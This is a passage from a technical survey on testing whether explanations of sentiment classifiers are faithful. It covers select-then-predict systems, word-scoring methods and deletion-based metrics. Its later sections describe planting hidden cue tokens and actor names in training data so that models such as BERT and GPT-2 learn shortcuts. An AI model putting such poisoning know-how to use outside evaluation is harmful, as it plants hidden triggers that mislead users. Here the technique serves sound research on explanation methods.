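Low accuracy doesn't make the explanations unfaithful. Xing and Cambria attribute all of the empirical risk to the parser, but the rules could also cause errors, since a definition of an emotion word may not predict what people feel. Someone whose bicycle was stolen might report sadness even though the script fits the definition of anger. Wierzbicka presents her scripts as conditions for emotion concepts, not for emotions themselves.

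There is some evidence that the definitions match ordinary usage. In *Something bad can now happen to me here*, Vanhatalo, Tissari and colleagues (2019) asked native Finnish speakers to connect explications with the Finnish words for seven emotions, including anger, fear and joy, and the participants made the expected matches. However, matching words to definitions is easier than predicting an emotion from an event. Running the rules on scripts that people had written or corrected would show how many of the errors came from the parser.

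### Why the parser wrote that script

In the example of the man who followed someone home, the parser may have produced "something bad can happen to me" because of the word "followed", or because "night" occurred in many of the frightening events it was trained on. The script and the label are the same in both cases. The explanation accurately shows how the script led to "fear", but it doesn't show how the parser got the script from the text, which is where much of the judgement about the writer's situation is made.

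The same gap exists in older two-stage systems called select-then-predict classifiers, which select some words from the text and predict the label from those words alone. Researchers have studied these classifiers more thoroughly, mostly on sentiment.

### Selecting words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one on beer reviews that came with star ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. A network called the generator selects words, and a second network, the encoder, predicts the rating from them. For a high appearance rating, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". For a single rating, training minimises

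cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (breaks)

where a break is any point at which the selection starts or stops, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily length and breaks count. The generator therefore learns to pick a few short phrases that are enough for a good prediction. It gets no examples of good selections.

For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a method based on attention weights. This shows that the selections were on topic. The argument that they are faithful rests instead on the encoder receiving only the selected words.

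The two networks are hard to train together, because a word is either in or out and the training procedure has to try out random selections. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that on sentences from film reviews, one version of this system scored anywhere from 0.49 to 0.83, depending on the random starting point. (The score is F1, which is 1 for perfect labelling.) They proposed a simpler method, FRESH, which trains its parts separately:

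1. An ordinary classifier learns to label the full texts, and a program scores each word by its attention weight or by how sensitive the output is to it.
2. The program keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch, and deletes the rest.
3. A new classifier learns to label the shortened texts and makes the final predictions.

Step 2 has to delete the other words because, in a modern language network, the vector for each word also carries information about its neighbours. A classifier that used only the vector for "gripping" could still be affected by "Spielberg". Deleting the other words before the new classifier receives the text prevents this. It also means that the scores in step 1 needn't be faithful to the ordinary classifier, since they only determine which words to keep and the explanation is about the new classifier.

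On film-review sentences, FRESH scored 0.81 using a fifth of the words, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that used all of them. On whole film reviews, it scored 0.94 using 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for the full text. The loss is probably smaller on whole reviews because 30% of an average review is over 200 words, while a fifth of an average sentence in the collection is three or four. For long reviews, FRESH therefore guarantees that the label depends only on the explanation with little loss of accuracy, but an explanation of over 200 words doesn't do much to narrow down which words mattered. Newer interpretable classifiers may avoid the loss of accuracy. Wei, Pan and Zhu report in *Fine-Grained Prototype-Based Interpretability for Operational Text Classification* that ProtoLens, which links parts of sentences to prototypes, matches or beats competitive baselines. But such links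 don't by themselves guarantee that the label depends on nothing else.

FRESH's explanations are faithful about which words reached the final classifier. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected those words, and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses them.

### How a selection can give away the label

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how such a system can keep its guarantee while giving worthless explanations. Suppose the selector computes the label, then marks words near the beginning of the text if the label is positive and near the end if it's negative. The predictor learns to go by position. The predicted label still depends only on the selection, but the selected words have nothing to do with the label. Nobody has to design this code, since training rewards anything that leads to correct predictions.

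Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether selections carry such information by training another network to guess each system's decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words themselves. Random guessing would be right half the time. For the system of Lei and colleagues, the network was right 59.7% of the time on film-review sentences and 69.1% on longer film reviews, compared with only 52.2% and 54.2% for FRESH. In a similar test on the longer reviews, counts of features such as commas and capital letters predicted the decision of Lei and colleagues' system 57.8% of the time when taken from the selected words and 51.2% when taken from the full text.

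Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the presence of this information doesn't prove that the predictors used it. The patterns could also arise without any signaling, for example if people tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. FRESH's lower figures make sense because its selector and final classifier are trained separately, so nothing rewards the selector for sending a signal that the classifier can pick up. The classifier can still learn any regularity that happens to be in the shortened texts, though.

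A selection can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review whose author found a history of Iran interesting and was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would turn the label positive. But the selector was also trained to pick words that people would pick, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns a negative label. The explanation is plausible, and "disappointed" was the predictor's only input, but "Iran" determined the label and the explanation doesn't mention it.

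Jacovi and Goldberg address this by reversing the order. The classifier labels the full text, a selector finds words that support the label, and the system verifies that the classifier gives the same label to those words alone. This removes the selector's influence on the label and doesn't reduce accuracy, but it no longer guarantees that the label depends only on the selected words. The system could select "gripping" and pass its own check even if the director's name had mattered more. The check shows only that the words are sufficient for the label, which researchers can also test on ordinary classifiers.

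### Checking the script against the text

The script-based system is better protected against secret codes because its rules are fixed, while a neural predictor can learn, for example, that early highlights mean praise. The parser can affect the label only through the contents of the slots, which anyone can read, and Xing and Cambria have released the full set of rules.

The fixed rules don't prevent the problem with "Iran", since a parser could respond to one part of the text and write a script about another. Xing and Cambria answer doubts about the parser by saying that the script can be audited line by line. Each line is checked for entailment, which means that someone who accepts the text as true should also accept the line. They have released a data set, EmoExpl-1200, that includes information about these checks.

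Such a check can find lines that the parser made up. If the script for "A man followed me home last night" included "I did something bad", that line would fail the check because nothing in the text supports it. The check also makes errors easier to locate. When a label is wrong and a line is false, the error came from the parser. If every line is true, either the script left out something important or the rules don't fit the case. FRESH has no equivalent, since both its selector and its final classifier are neural networks.

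A passed check shows that the line is true of the text, but not that the parser wrote it for that reason. Suppose a sentiment system of this kind read the review of the film about Iran and wrote "I wanted this film to be longer" and "I felt something bad because of this". Both lines are true, and a rule could turn them into a negative label. Now suppose "Iran" were replaced with "Hawaii" and the parser wrote "I think this film is good", which is also true. Every line in both scripts would pass, even though the place name had decided the label. Checking lines one at a time can't detect this, because the fault is in which true lines the parser included.

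Comparing the two scripts would expose the problem here, but only because we know which word to change. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests like this, which look only at a model's outputs, measure whether the model is self-consistent rather than whether its explanations are faithful. A model that has passed so far might fail on the next edit. The paper is about free-text explanations, but the argument applies equally to a parser that outputs a script. If another neural network does the entailment checks, its errors add to the uncertainty.

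### A parser that never sees the labels

Whether the parser can determine the label in advance depends partly on how it was trained. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a selector could give honest summaries if it had no access to the final task, though they knew of no select-then-predict system built this way. Some rule-based sentiment systems come close.

One such classifier is part of SALSA, a project described in *Dancing in the syntax forest* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Imran and colleagues, 2024). A neural parser turns a sentence into a tree of its grammatical structure, a dictionary supplies the polarity of individual words, and rules combine the polarities along the tree. The rules cover negation, words like "really" that strengthen an opinion, and "but", and are meant for sentences such as "This phone is expensive, and it's not at all good". An older tool, SentiStrength, gives this sentence the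 same result when "expensive" and "good" are swapped, because it doesn't correctly identify what "not" applies to. SALSA's tree records what "not" applies to, so a reader can follow how the rules produced the polarity.

SALSA's parser is also a learned network and can get the grammar wrong. But in the rule-based version it learns to recover grammar, so its training doesn't reward it for producing trees that lead to a particular sentiment. Someone who knows the grammar of the language could spot a mistake in the tree. The project is also exploring a version without rules, where one network learns grammar and sentiment together, but this would give up the advantage of training the parser separately from sentiment.

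The drawback is that these classifiers depend more on the dictionary. Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues accept that pretrained language models can be more accurate than systems with an explicit parser. In "A man followed me home last night", no single word is clearly negative and nothing is negated, so grammar rules have nothing to combine. Xing and Cambria's parser can handle the sentence because it has learned to infer what the event means for the writer, but its script can't explain that step.

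## Removing words to test which ones the classifier used

The two-stage systems in the previous section compute the label from a script or a few selected words. Most sentiment classifiers process the whole text, so any word could have affected the label. To find out which words did, researchers usually have a separate program score the words, then test the scores by deleting words and running the classifier again.

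Suppose a classifier gives the Spielberg review and four shortened versions these (invented) probabilities of being positive:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A gripping film from Spielberg | 0.90 |
| A film from Spielberg | 0.87 |
| A gripping film from | 0.45 |
| Spielberg | 0.88 |
| gripping | 0.52 |

The classifier seems to rely mainly on the director's name. We could try every shortened version of a five-word text, but a long review has too many, so scoring methods use samples or shortcuts.

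### Three ways to score words

Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023), in *PERCY*, used three of the best-known methods on sentiment classifiers: LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. A program makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum g to the results. It looks for the weights that minimise

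Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a copy, f(z) is the classifier's probability for it, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Only a fixed number of words can have nonzero weights, and these weights are the scores.

If we allow two words and use the first three rows of the table, this sum fits perfectly:

g = 0.42 + 0.03 · (1 if "gripping" is present) + 0.45 · (1 if "Spielberg" is present)

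It also predicts 0.87 for "Spielberg" alone, where the classifier gives 0.88, and 0.45 for "gripping" alone, where the classifier gives 0.52. The weight on "Spielberg" is 15 times the weight on "gripping".

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME gave high scores to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

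They also warn that if a classifier is highly non-linear even for texts close to the original, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies are another source of error, because a different sample can produce different scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) therefore averages its LIME results over three random seeds.

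Shapley values come from game theory and divide the classifier's output among the words. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, show how to compute them in two steps. The first works out what each group of words L adds beyond the smaller groups inside it:

μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) · f(S), summed over all groups S within L

f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, and |L| is the number of words in L. The second step splits each group's contribution equally among its members:

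Shapley value of word i = Σ μ(L) / |L|, summed over all groups L that contain i

For example, suppose a classifier's output is above zero for favourable texts, below zero for unfavourable ones, and zero for a blank text. It gives −0.1 for "not", −0.7 for "bad" and 0.6 for "not bad". The output for "not bad" is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.4 higher than the sum of the outputs for its two words, and the Shapley calculation credits half of this difference to each word. The Shapley value is therefore −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6 for "not" and −0.7 + 0.7 = 0 for "bad".

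The values add up to the output of 0.6, as Shapley values always do. But the zero for "bad" is misleading, since the word lowers the output by 0.7 on its own and raises it by 0.7 after "not". The exact calculation is slow because a text of 20 words has over a million groups, so programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values from a sample of them.

Integrated gradients measures slopes instead of deleting words. A slope, or gradient, is how fast the output changes when one of the numbers representing a word changes slightly. The slope at the actual text can be misleading, because the probability barely changes once a classifier is nearly certain. In the word-count classifier from the first section, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so every word in a very clear review would seem unimportant.

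To avoid this, the method averages the slope along a path from a blank baseline b to the text x:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the full text. Gupta and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output close to zero. A network represents each word by hundreds of numbers, so the program has to combine hundreds of scores into one for each word.

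### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These methods often disagree about the same text, so researchers need a way to test the scores. The most common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who in *ERASER* assembled seven datasets, including one of film reviews, and proposed two measures. For an explanation that names the words r in a text x,

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

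sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

where p is always the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the full text. If the named words matter, deleting them should lower this probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they are enough to support the label, keeping only them should lower it very little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

The Spielberg review gives these scores:

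| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "gripping" | 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 | 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38 |
| "Spielberg" | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |

"Spielberg" is clearly the better explanation on both measures.

Neither measure considers how large the scores are, only which words score highest. Suppose one method gives "Spielberg" 0.45 and "gripping" 0.03, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.06. Both rank "Spielberg" first, so they get the same results. Shanklin and colleagues compare these measures with a third, infidelity, which does depend on the size of the scores. It squares the difference between the predicted and actual changes, then averages over many deletions. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the probability by 0.45, so the squared error is zero for the first method and 0.45² ≈ 0.20 for the second.

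Deletion can test only part of a commonsense explanation, because such explanations go beyond the text. For example, one explanation is that the review is positive because "gripping" is linked to excitement. We can delete "gripping", but "excitement" isn't in the review. A comprehensiveness of 0.03 is still strong evidence against the explanation, because the link starts from a word that barely affected the label.

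We would learn less from a high score. Suppose that deleting "murdered" from "Roberta murdered Elmo" lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.95 to 0.40. The word would matter to the classifier, but we would expect the same result whether the classifier reasoned from murder to fear or had only learned that "murdered" is common in negative texts.

### Results on film reviews and tweets

When a method scores every word, researchers must choose how many of the top-scoring words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. This works for their film reviews, which average 774 words and punctuation marks, but 1% of a 20-word tweet is less than one word.

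The experiment tested three kinds of scores on a classifier that combines BERT, a pretrained language network, with a second network. The classifier labels film reviews accurately, with an F1 of 0.97 out of 1.

| Word scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 |
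| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three did much better than random numbers. LIME did best, but deleting its top words lowered the probability by only 0.187 on average. Long reviews tend to repeat the same opinion, so the remaining words usually still support the label.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison of explanation methods on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences. They used BERT and two older kinds of network, and replaced words with a neutral placeholder in steps of 10%, starting with the words each method scored highest. In their tests, gradient-based methods were the most faithful, and LIME, Shapley values and deleting one word at a time were considerably less so.

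They also averaged faithfulness with four other properties, such as agreement with words that people had highlighted, to get an overall score. On tweets with BERT, the best gradient method scored 0.754, LIME scored 0.553 and random numbers scored 0.185. On film reviews, random numbers scored 0.517, higher than a Shapley method (0.481) and one-at-a-time deletion (0.323). Small choices within a method can change the score a lot. The gradient method that scored 0.754 combined the numbers for each word by taking the length of the vector they form. Taking their mean instead lowered the score to 0.307.

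LIME therefore did better than gradients in one study and worse in the other. The studies differ in their networks, in whether they deleted or replaced words, and in whether they measured the fall in probability or in classification performance. A sentiment explanation can't be assumed faithful just because it comes from LIME or from gradients, so it needs to be tested on the classifier it explains.

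*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) also reports mixed results. It compares several explanation methods on a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters, which judged whether one sentence follows from another and sorted medical cases by urgency. On the sentence task, comprehensiveness measured in log-odds was 4.80 for LIME, 4.71 for Kernel SHAP and 4.14 for deleting one word at a time.

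None of this concerned sentiment, but the likely reason applies there too. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word may barely change the classifier's output because the other remains. Deleting one word at a time then gives both words low scores, while LIME and Kernel SHAP also try copies of the review with both words missing.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies sentiment in film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, but it scores features inside a language model instead of words. The study altered each of 116 features and recorded the effect. The size of the SHAP scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. For direction, meaning whether a feature makes the label more or less likely, the correlation was not significantly different from zero. Word scores may not have the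 same weakness, but if they did, an explanation could present a word that counted against a positive label as a reason for it.

Some recent comparisons don't measure faithfulness. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients, SHAP and an attention-based method to SST-2, but it judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

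### The strangeness of a text with missing words

"A gripping film from" is an incomplete phrase, and the classifier has probably never been trained on anything like it. When the classifier's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, some of the fall may be due to the broken ending rather than the loss of the name. The main objection to deletion tests is that they measure how the classifier treats kinds of text that were rare or absent in its training data, although they are meant to show how it treated the original text.

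The error can also go the other way. Atanasova and colleagues cite a finding by Feng and others that models can remain confident when only a few nonsensical words are left. The 0.88 for "Spielberg" alone might therefore show that the classifier is overconfident about fragments, in which case we could learn little about the full review from the excellent sufficiency score of 0.02.

A result on legal texts may be an example of this problem. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a classifier with an added penalty meant to reduce bias. Its classification performance stayed the same, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The penalty may have changed how the network responds to fragments while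 hardly changing how it treats whole documents. If so, sufficiency partly measures something that doesn't affect ordinary use.

Many programs replace the removed word with a placeholder, which keeps the text the same length, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But a row of placeholders may be as unlike the text the classifier was trained on as a gap is.

Comparing a method with random scores partly controls for the strangeness of texts with words removed. Random deletion also produces strange texts, so strangeness alone can't easily explain why LIME's comprehensiveness on film reviews was three times that of random scores. But some deletions produce stranger texts than others. For example, removing "film" from a sentence damages its grammar more than removing "gripping".

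Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, study a gentler test. It randomly blanks out words by setting their vectors to zero, with a probability that depends on each word's score, and averages over 15 random draws. The original version was unfair because methods that give high scores to many words kept more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept about 18. As expected, random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better).

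Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They tested eight methods and random scores on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With this change, all eight methods beat random scores on sufficiency, on both SST-2 and the long reviews. The methods did much less well against random scores on comprehensiveness. On SST-2, random scores ranked second out of nine with one model (0.312, against 0.315 for the top method) and first with the other (0.466, against 0.458 for the next best).

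The scoring methods may have failed to find the words these models depend on, or the test may be unable to detect when a method succeeds. The test counts any change in the model's output, including changes unrelated to sentiment, so general damage to the text can raise the score. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural ones.

### Retraining, and training with gaps

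ROAR, a procedure Hooker and colleagues developed for image classifiers, addresses the objection more thoroughly. Researchers remove the highest-scoring parts of every training and test example, then train a new classifier on what is left of the training examples. The new classifier has learned from examples with gaps, so if it does badly on the test examples, the missing parts probably contained useful information.

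But ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that needs explaining. Suppose we remove "Spielberg" from all the reviews and retrain. The new classifier may learn to use "gripping" and do just as well as the old one. That wouldn't show that the old classifier hadn't relied on the name. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it changes the model, while the other measures test a fixed model on different inputs.

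Andreas Madsen and his colleagues proposed repeating the procedure in small steps. A program masks the words with the highest scores, retrains the classifier, scores the remaining words for the new classifier, and masks the next few. In our example, it would mask "Spielberg" in the first round. If the retrained classifier relied on "gripping" instead, that word would get a high score and be masked in the second round, and performance should then fall. This deals with words that can substitute for each other, but each round still produces a new classifier.

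Their other proposal avoids this by training the classifier to accept masked text from the start. A program masks random words in some training examples, from none of the words to all of them. The classifier learns to give sensible probabilities when part of a text is missing, so researchers can test the same classifier that makes the predictions. If the classifier gave 0.45 to "A gripping film from [masked]", that would be a fair estimate of the probability that the other words support.

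The method only works if someone trains the classifier this way, so we can't use it to test whether explanations for an existing commercial sentiment classifier are faithful. FRESH, the select-then-predict system from the previous section, has the same advantage and limitation because its final classifier is trained on shortened texts.

### Scores for combinations of words

Even with perfect deletions, scores for single words leave out how the words interact. In the "not bad" example, "bad" got a Shapley value of zero although it had a large effect both alone and after "not". Schnake and colleagues address this with SymbXAI, which scores logical statements, called queries, about which words are present or absent.

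The method starts from the group contributions μ(L) used for Shapley values. To score a query, a program adds up the contributions of the groups for which it is true:

- "not" AND "bad" is true only of the pair, so it scores 1.4.
- "not" AND NOT "bad" is true only of "not" by itself, so it scores −0.1.
- "bad" AND NOT "not" is true only of "bad" by itself, so it scores −0.7.

The three scores add up to the output of 0.6. They show that "bad" is negative by itself but helps make the pair positive, which could not be seen from the zero. Schnake and colleagues ran such queries on a BERT classifier with the sentence "That was not bad". A standard method gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". SymbXAI gave a high score to the combination and a low score to each word without the other.

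Schnake and colleagues tested whether queries improve on single-word scores by deleting words one at a time and tracking the classifier's raw output for the correct label. A better deletion order lowers the output faster, which gives a smaller area under the curve. They compared SymbXAI with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network, and PredDiff, which measures the effect of removing each word.

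| Test texts | SymbXAI | LRP | PredDiff | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 film-review sentences | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.91 |
| 97 whole film reviews | −5.42 | −4.78 | −4.52 | 0.27 |

SymbXAI did best on both collections, although all three methods did far better than a random order. Part of its lead comes from choosing the words one at a time, whereas LRP and PredDiff rank them all once at the start. At each step, SymbXAI picks the word whose removal should leave the lowest output, given the words already removed, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The result shows that queries are good at predicting the effects of deletion. The test is still open to the objection about strange texts, because the researchers simply removed the words.

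The number of possible queries is enormous, so SymbXAI can also search for the one that best matches the pattern of contributions. The search covers groups of at most four words to keep it fast. Schnake and colleagues ran it on 36 sentences of the form "A but B" in which the two parts have opposite sentiments and B's sentiment matches the label, such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so." The best query required words from B in 83.9% of cases and the absence of words from A in 93.5%.

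They conclude that the classifier ignores the first part of such sentences and focuses on the second. To check this, they gave it only the second part of 410 sentences. Its accuracy was 84.39%, compared with 84.63% for the full sentences, a difference of one sentence. This shows that the second part is usually enough for a correct label. It doesn't quite show that the classifier ignores the first part in full sentences, because a word there could still change the probability without changing the label.

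### Checking whether classifiers follow the rule for "but"

Gupta and colleagues studied the same kind of sentence and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They examined neurosymbolic systems meant to teach a neural network that the clause after "but" decides the sentiment. The systems' developers had cited improved accuracy as evidence that the networks learned the rule. But a classifier could correctly label "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" as negative because of "bad", which is in the wrong clause.

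Their PERCY score uses LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients to look for such cases. A sentence of the form "A but B" counts as a success only if

- the label is correct,
- the words in B contributed more to it, on average, than the words in A, and
- the difference is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05).

The score is the share of sentences that pass. Sentences with "yet" follow the same rule, but in sentences with "though" or "while", the first clause should contribute more.

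Gupta and colleagues tested 40 classifiers, which combined two kinds of network, five ways of turning words into vectors, and two training options that were each switched on or off. On film-review sentences and tweets, all 40 scored below 25%. The classifier with the best score on film reviews, 24.7%, had an accuracy of 82.2%. Two others labelled 98.3% of the sentences correctly but scored only about 23%. SentiBERT, a language network designed to capture sentence structure, scored below 10%.

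The classifiers' ranking by accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by PERCY score; the highest rank correlation was 0.15. This is surprising because a correct label is one of PERCY's conditions, which should make the two rankings more similar. The low correlation supports the earlier criticism of SenticNet 8, whose published evaluation measures only how well it labels tweets.

However, a sentence can fail even if the classifier used the right clause, either because its label is wrong or because the clauses are so short that even a large difference isn't significant. A classifier with a PERCY score of 25% may therefore have used the right clause in more than 25% of sentences. If the word scores were random, at most about 5% of sentences should pass, so most of these classifiers did better than chance.

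Some sentences also fail the test when the classifier has done nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues discuss a review that calls a film a "crass, contrived" sequel that "not only fails on its own, but makes you second guess your affection for ...". Both halves are negative, so there's no reason for the classifier to rely only on the second. Schnake and colleagues used a different classifier and only sentences with a real contrast. These differences may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

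PERCY's most important assumption is that the explainer's scores are faithful to the classifier, and this may not hold for LIME. A classifier might follow the rule perfectly and disregard everything before "but". Some of LIME's copies of the sentence will lack the word "but", and in those copies the classifier will use the first clause. LIME fits one weighted sum to all the copies, so words in the first clause can get substantial scores even though they had no effect on the label of the full sentence. The classifier could then fail the test because of how LIME works.

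Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that explainers are imperfect, and they tested them. They found that the scores stayed fairly stable when they changed a sentence slightly, and that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the 40 classifiers similarly, with rank correlations above 0.5. But a fixed dictionary of word scores would also be stable without reflecting the classifier. Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence when they share a source of error, and LIME and SHAP both rely on texts with missing words.

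The explainers also give different estimates of how often a classifier follows the rule. For the simplest network on film reviews, the PERCY score was 13.4% with LIME, 7.7% with SHAP and 6.3% with integrated gradients. To find out which score is most accurate, researchers would need a classifier whose basis for its predictions is already known, which they can create by planting a cue in its training data.

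## Experiments in which the cue the model uses is known

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four scoring methods explain the same sentiment prediction. They differ most over the name "eastwood". One gradient method gives it the highest score in the sentence, LIME gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names couldn't tell from these scores whether it does. A deletion test might not help much, because its result partly depends on how the classifier treats sentences with words missing.

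Researchers can train a classifier on data with an added cue that determines the label, confirm that the classifier uses the cue, and then check which explanation methods find it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this approach as important because, unlike the words that people highlight, it provides a known right answer about what the model uses.

### Planting a cue and checking that the classifier uses it

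Bastings and colleagues worked with film-review sentences (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each training set by 20% with copies of existing texts. In each copy they inserted made-up tokens at random positions and set the label according to the tokens, whatever the text said. They used three kinds of cue, shown here for sentiment:

- **Single token:** #0 makes the label negative and #1 makes it positive.
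- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these effects only if a certain third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label is negative if #0 comes before #1 and positive if #1 comes before #0.

The two-token cues imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10". Earlier studies found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains such a rating. The "3" means little without the "10". To make the classifier learn the combination, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these cues into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels.

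Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use it, so the experiments included test sets in which every text contained the cue and the label depended only on the cue. Classifiers trained with the cue got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text evidently didn't help, so the high scores must have come from the cue. Training with the cue lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the classifiers could still perform their original task.

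In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an experiment that planted backgrounds in pictures of dogs and birds. They found that a classifier could do well using only the background or only the animal, so nobody could say which one an explanation should highlight. To fix this, they kept each original label with probability r, flipped it otherwise, and then planted a cue that matched the new labels. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r is 0.5. A much higher score on a large test set shows that the classifier uses the cue.

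### Which methods found the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, which is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. For a cue with two tokens, a method scores 1 if they are its two highest-ranked tokens and 0.5 if only one of them is. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that here reads the text in both directions. These are the results on sentiment, using one of the better settings for integrated gradients and LIME:

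| Network and method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: pair | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
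| LSTM, gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The length of the gradient vector identified the cue tokens almost perfectly for BERT. For the LSTM, it found single-token cues but only about half of the tokens in the other cues. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own vector found all the single-token cues for the LSTM but only 29% of them for BERT on SST-2. A method that works on one network can therefore fail on another, even with the same data and cue, and a method that works when the cue is a single token can fail when it is a pair.

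The methods' settings also mattered. Taking the mean of the gradient vector instead of its length cut precision for BERT by more than half, which agrees with Atanasova and colleagues' result in the previous section. Integrated gradients found 71% of the ordered pairs in SST-2 with a baseline of mask tokens, but 14% with a baseline of padding tokens. LIME was the most consistent method across the two networks, provided it used at least 1,000 altered copies of each text.

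The best method for BERT is limited for explaining sentiment because it scores each word by a vector's length, which is never negative. The score shows that a word mattered but not whether it counted for or against the label.

All these figures come from one trained copy of each classifier, and Bastings and colleagues warn that other cues or larger networks might give different results. They suggest that researchers plant the type of cue they suspect in their own kind of classifier and use whichever method finds it.

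### Actors' names in film reviews

Made-up tokens in a sixth of the training examples are a much stronger signal than a director's name usually is. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a cue closer to the Spielberg case. They replaced actors' names in a small share of IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label short extracts.

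With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, or roughly 75 out of 24,862, the effect was already large:

| Reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

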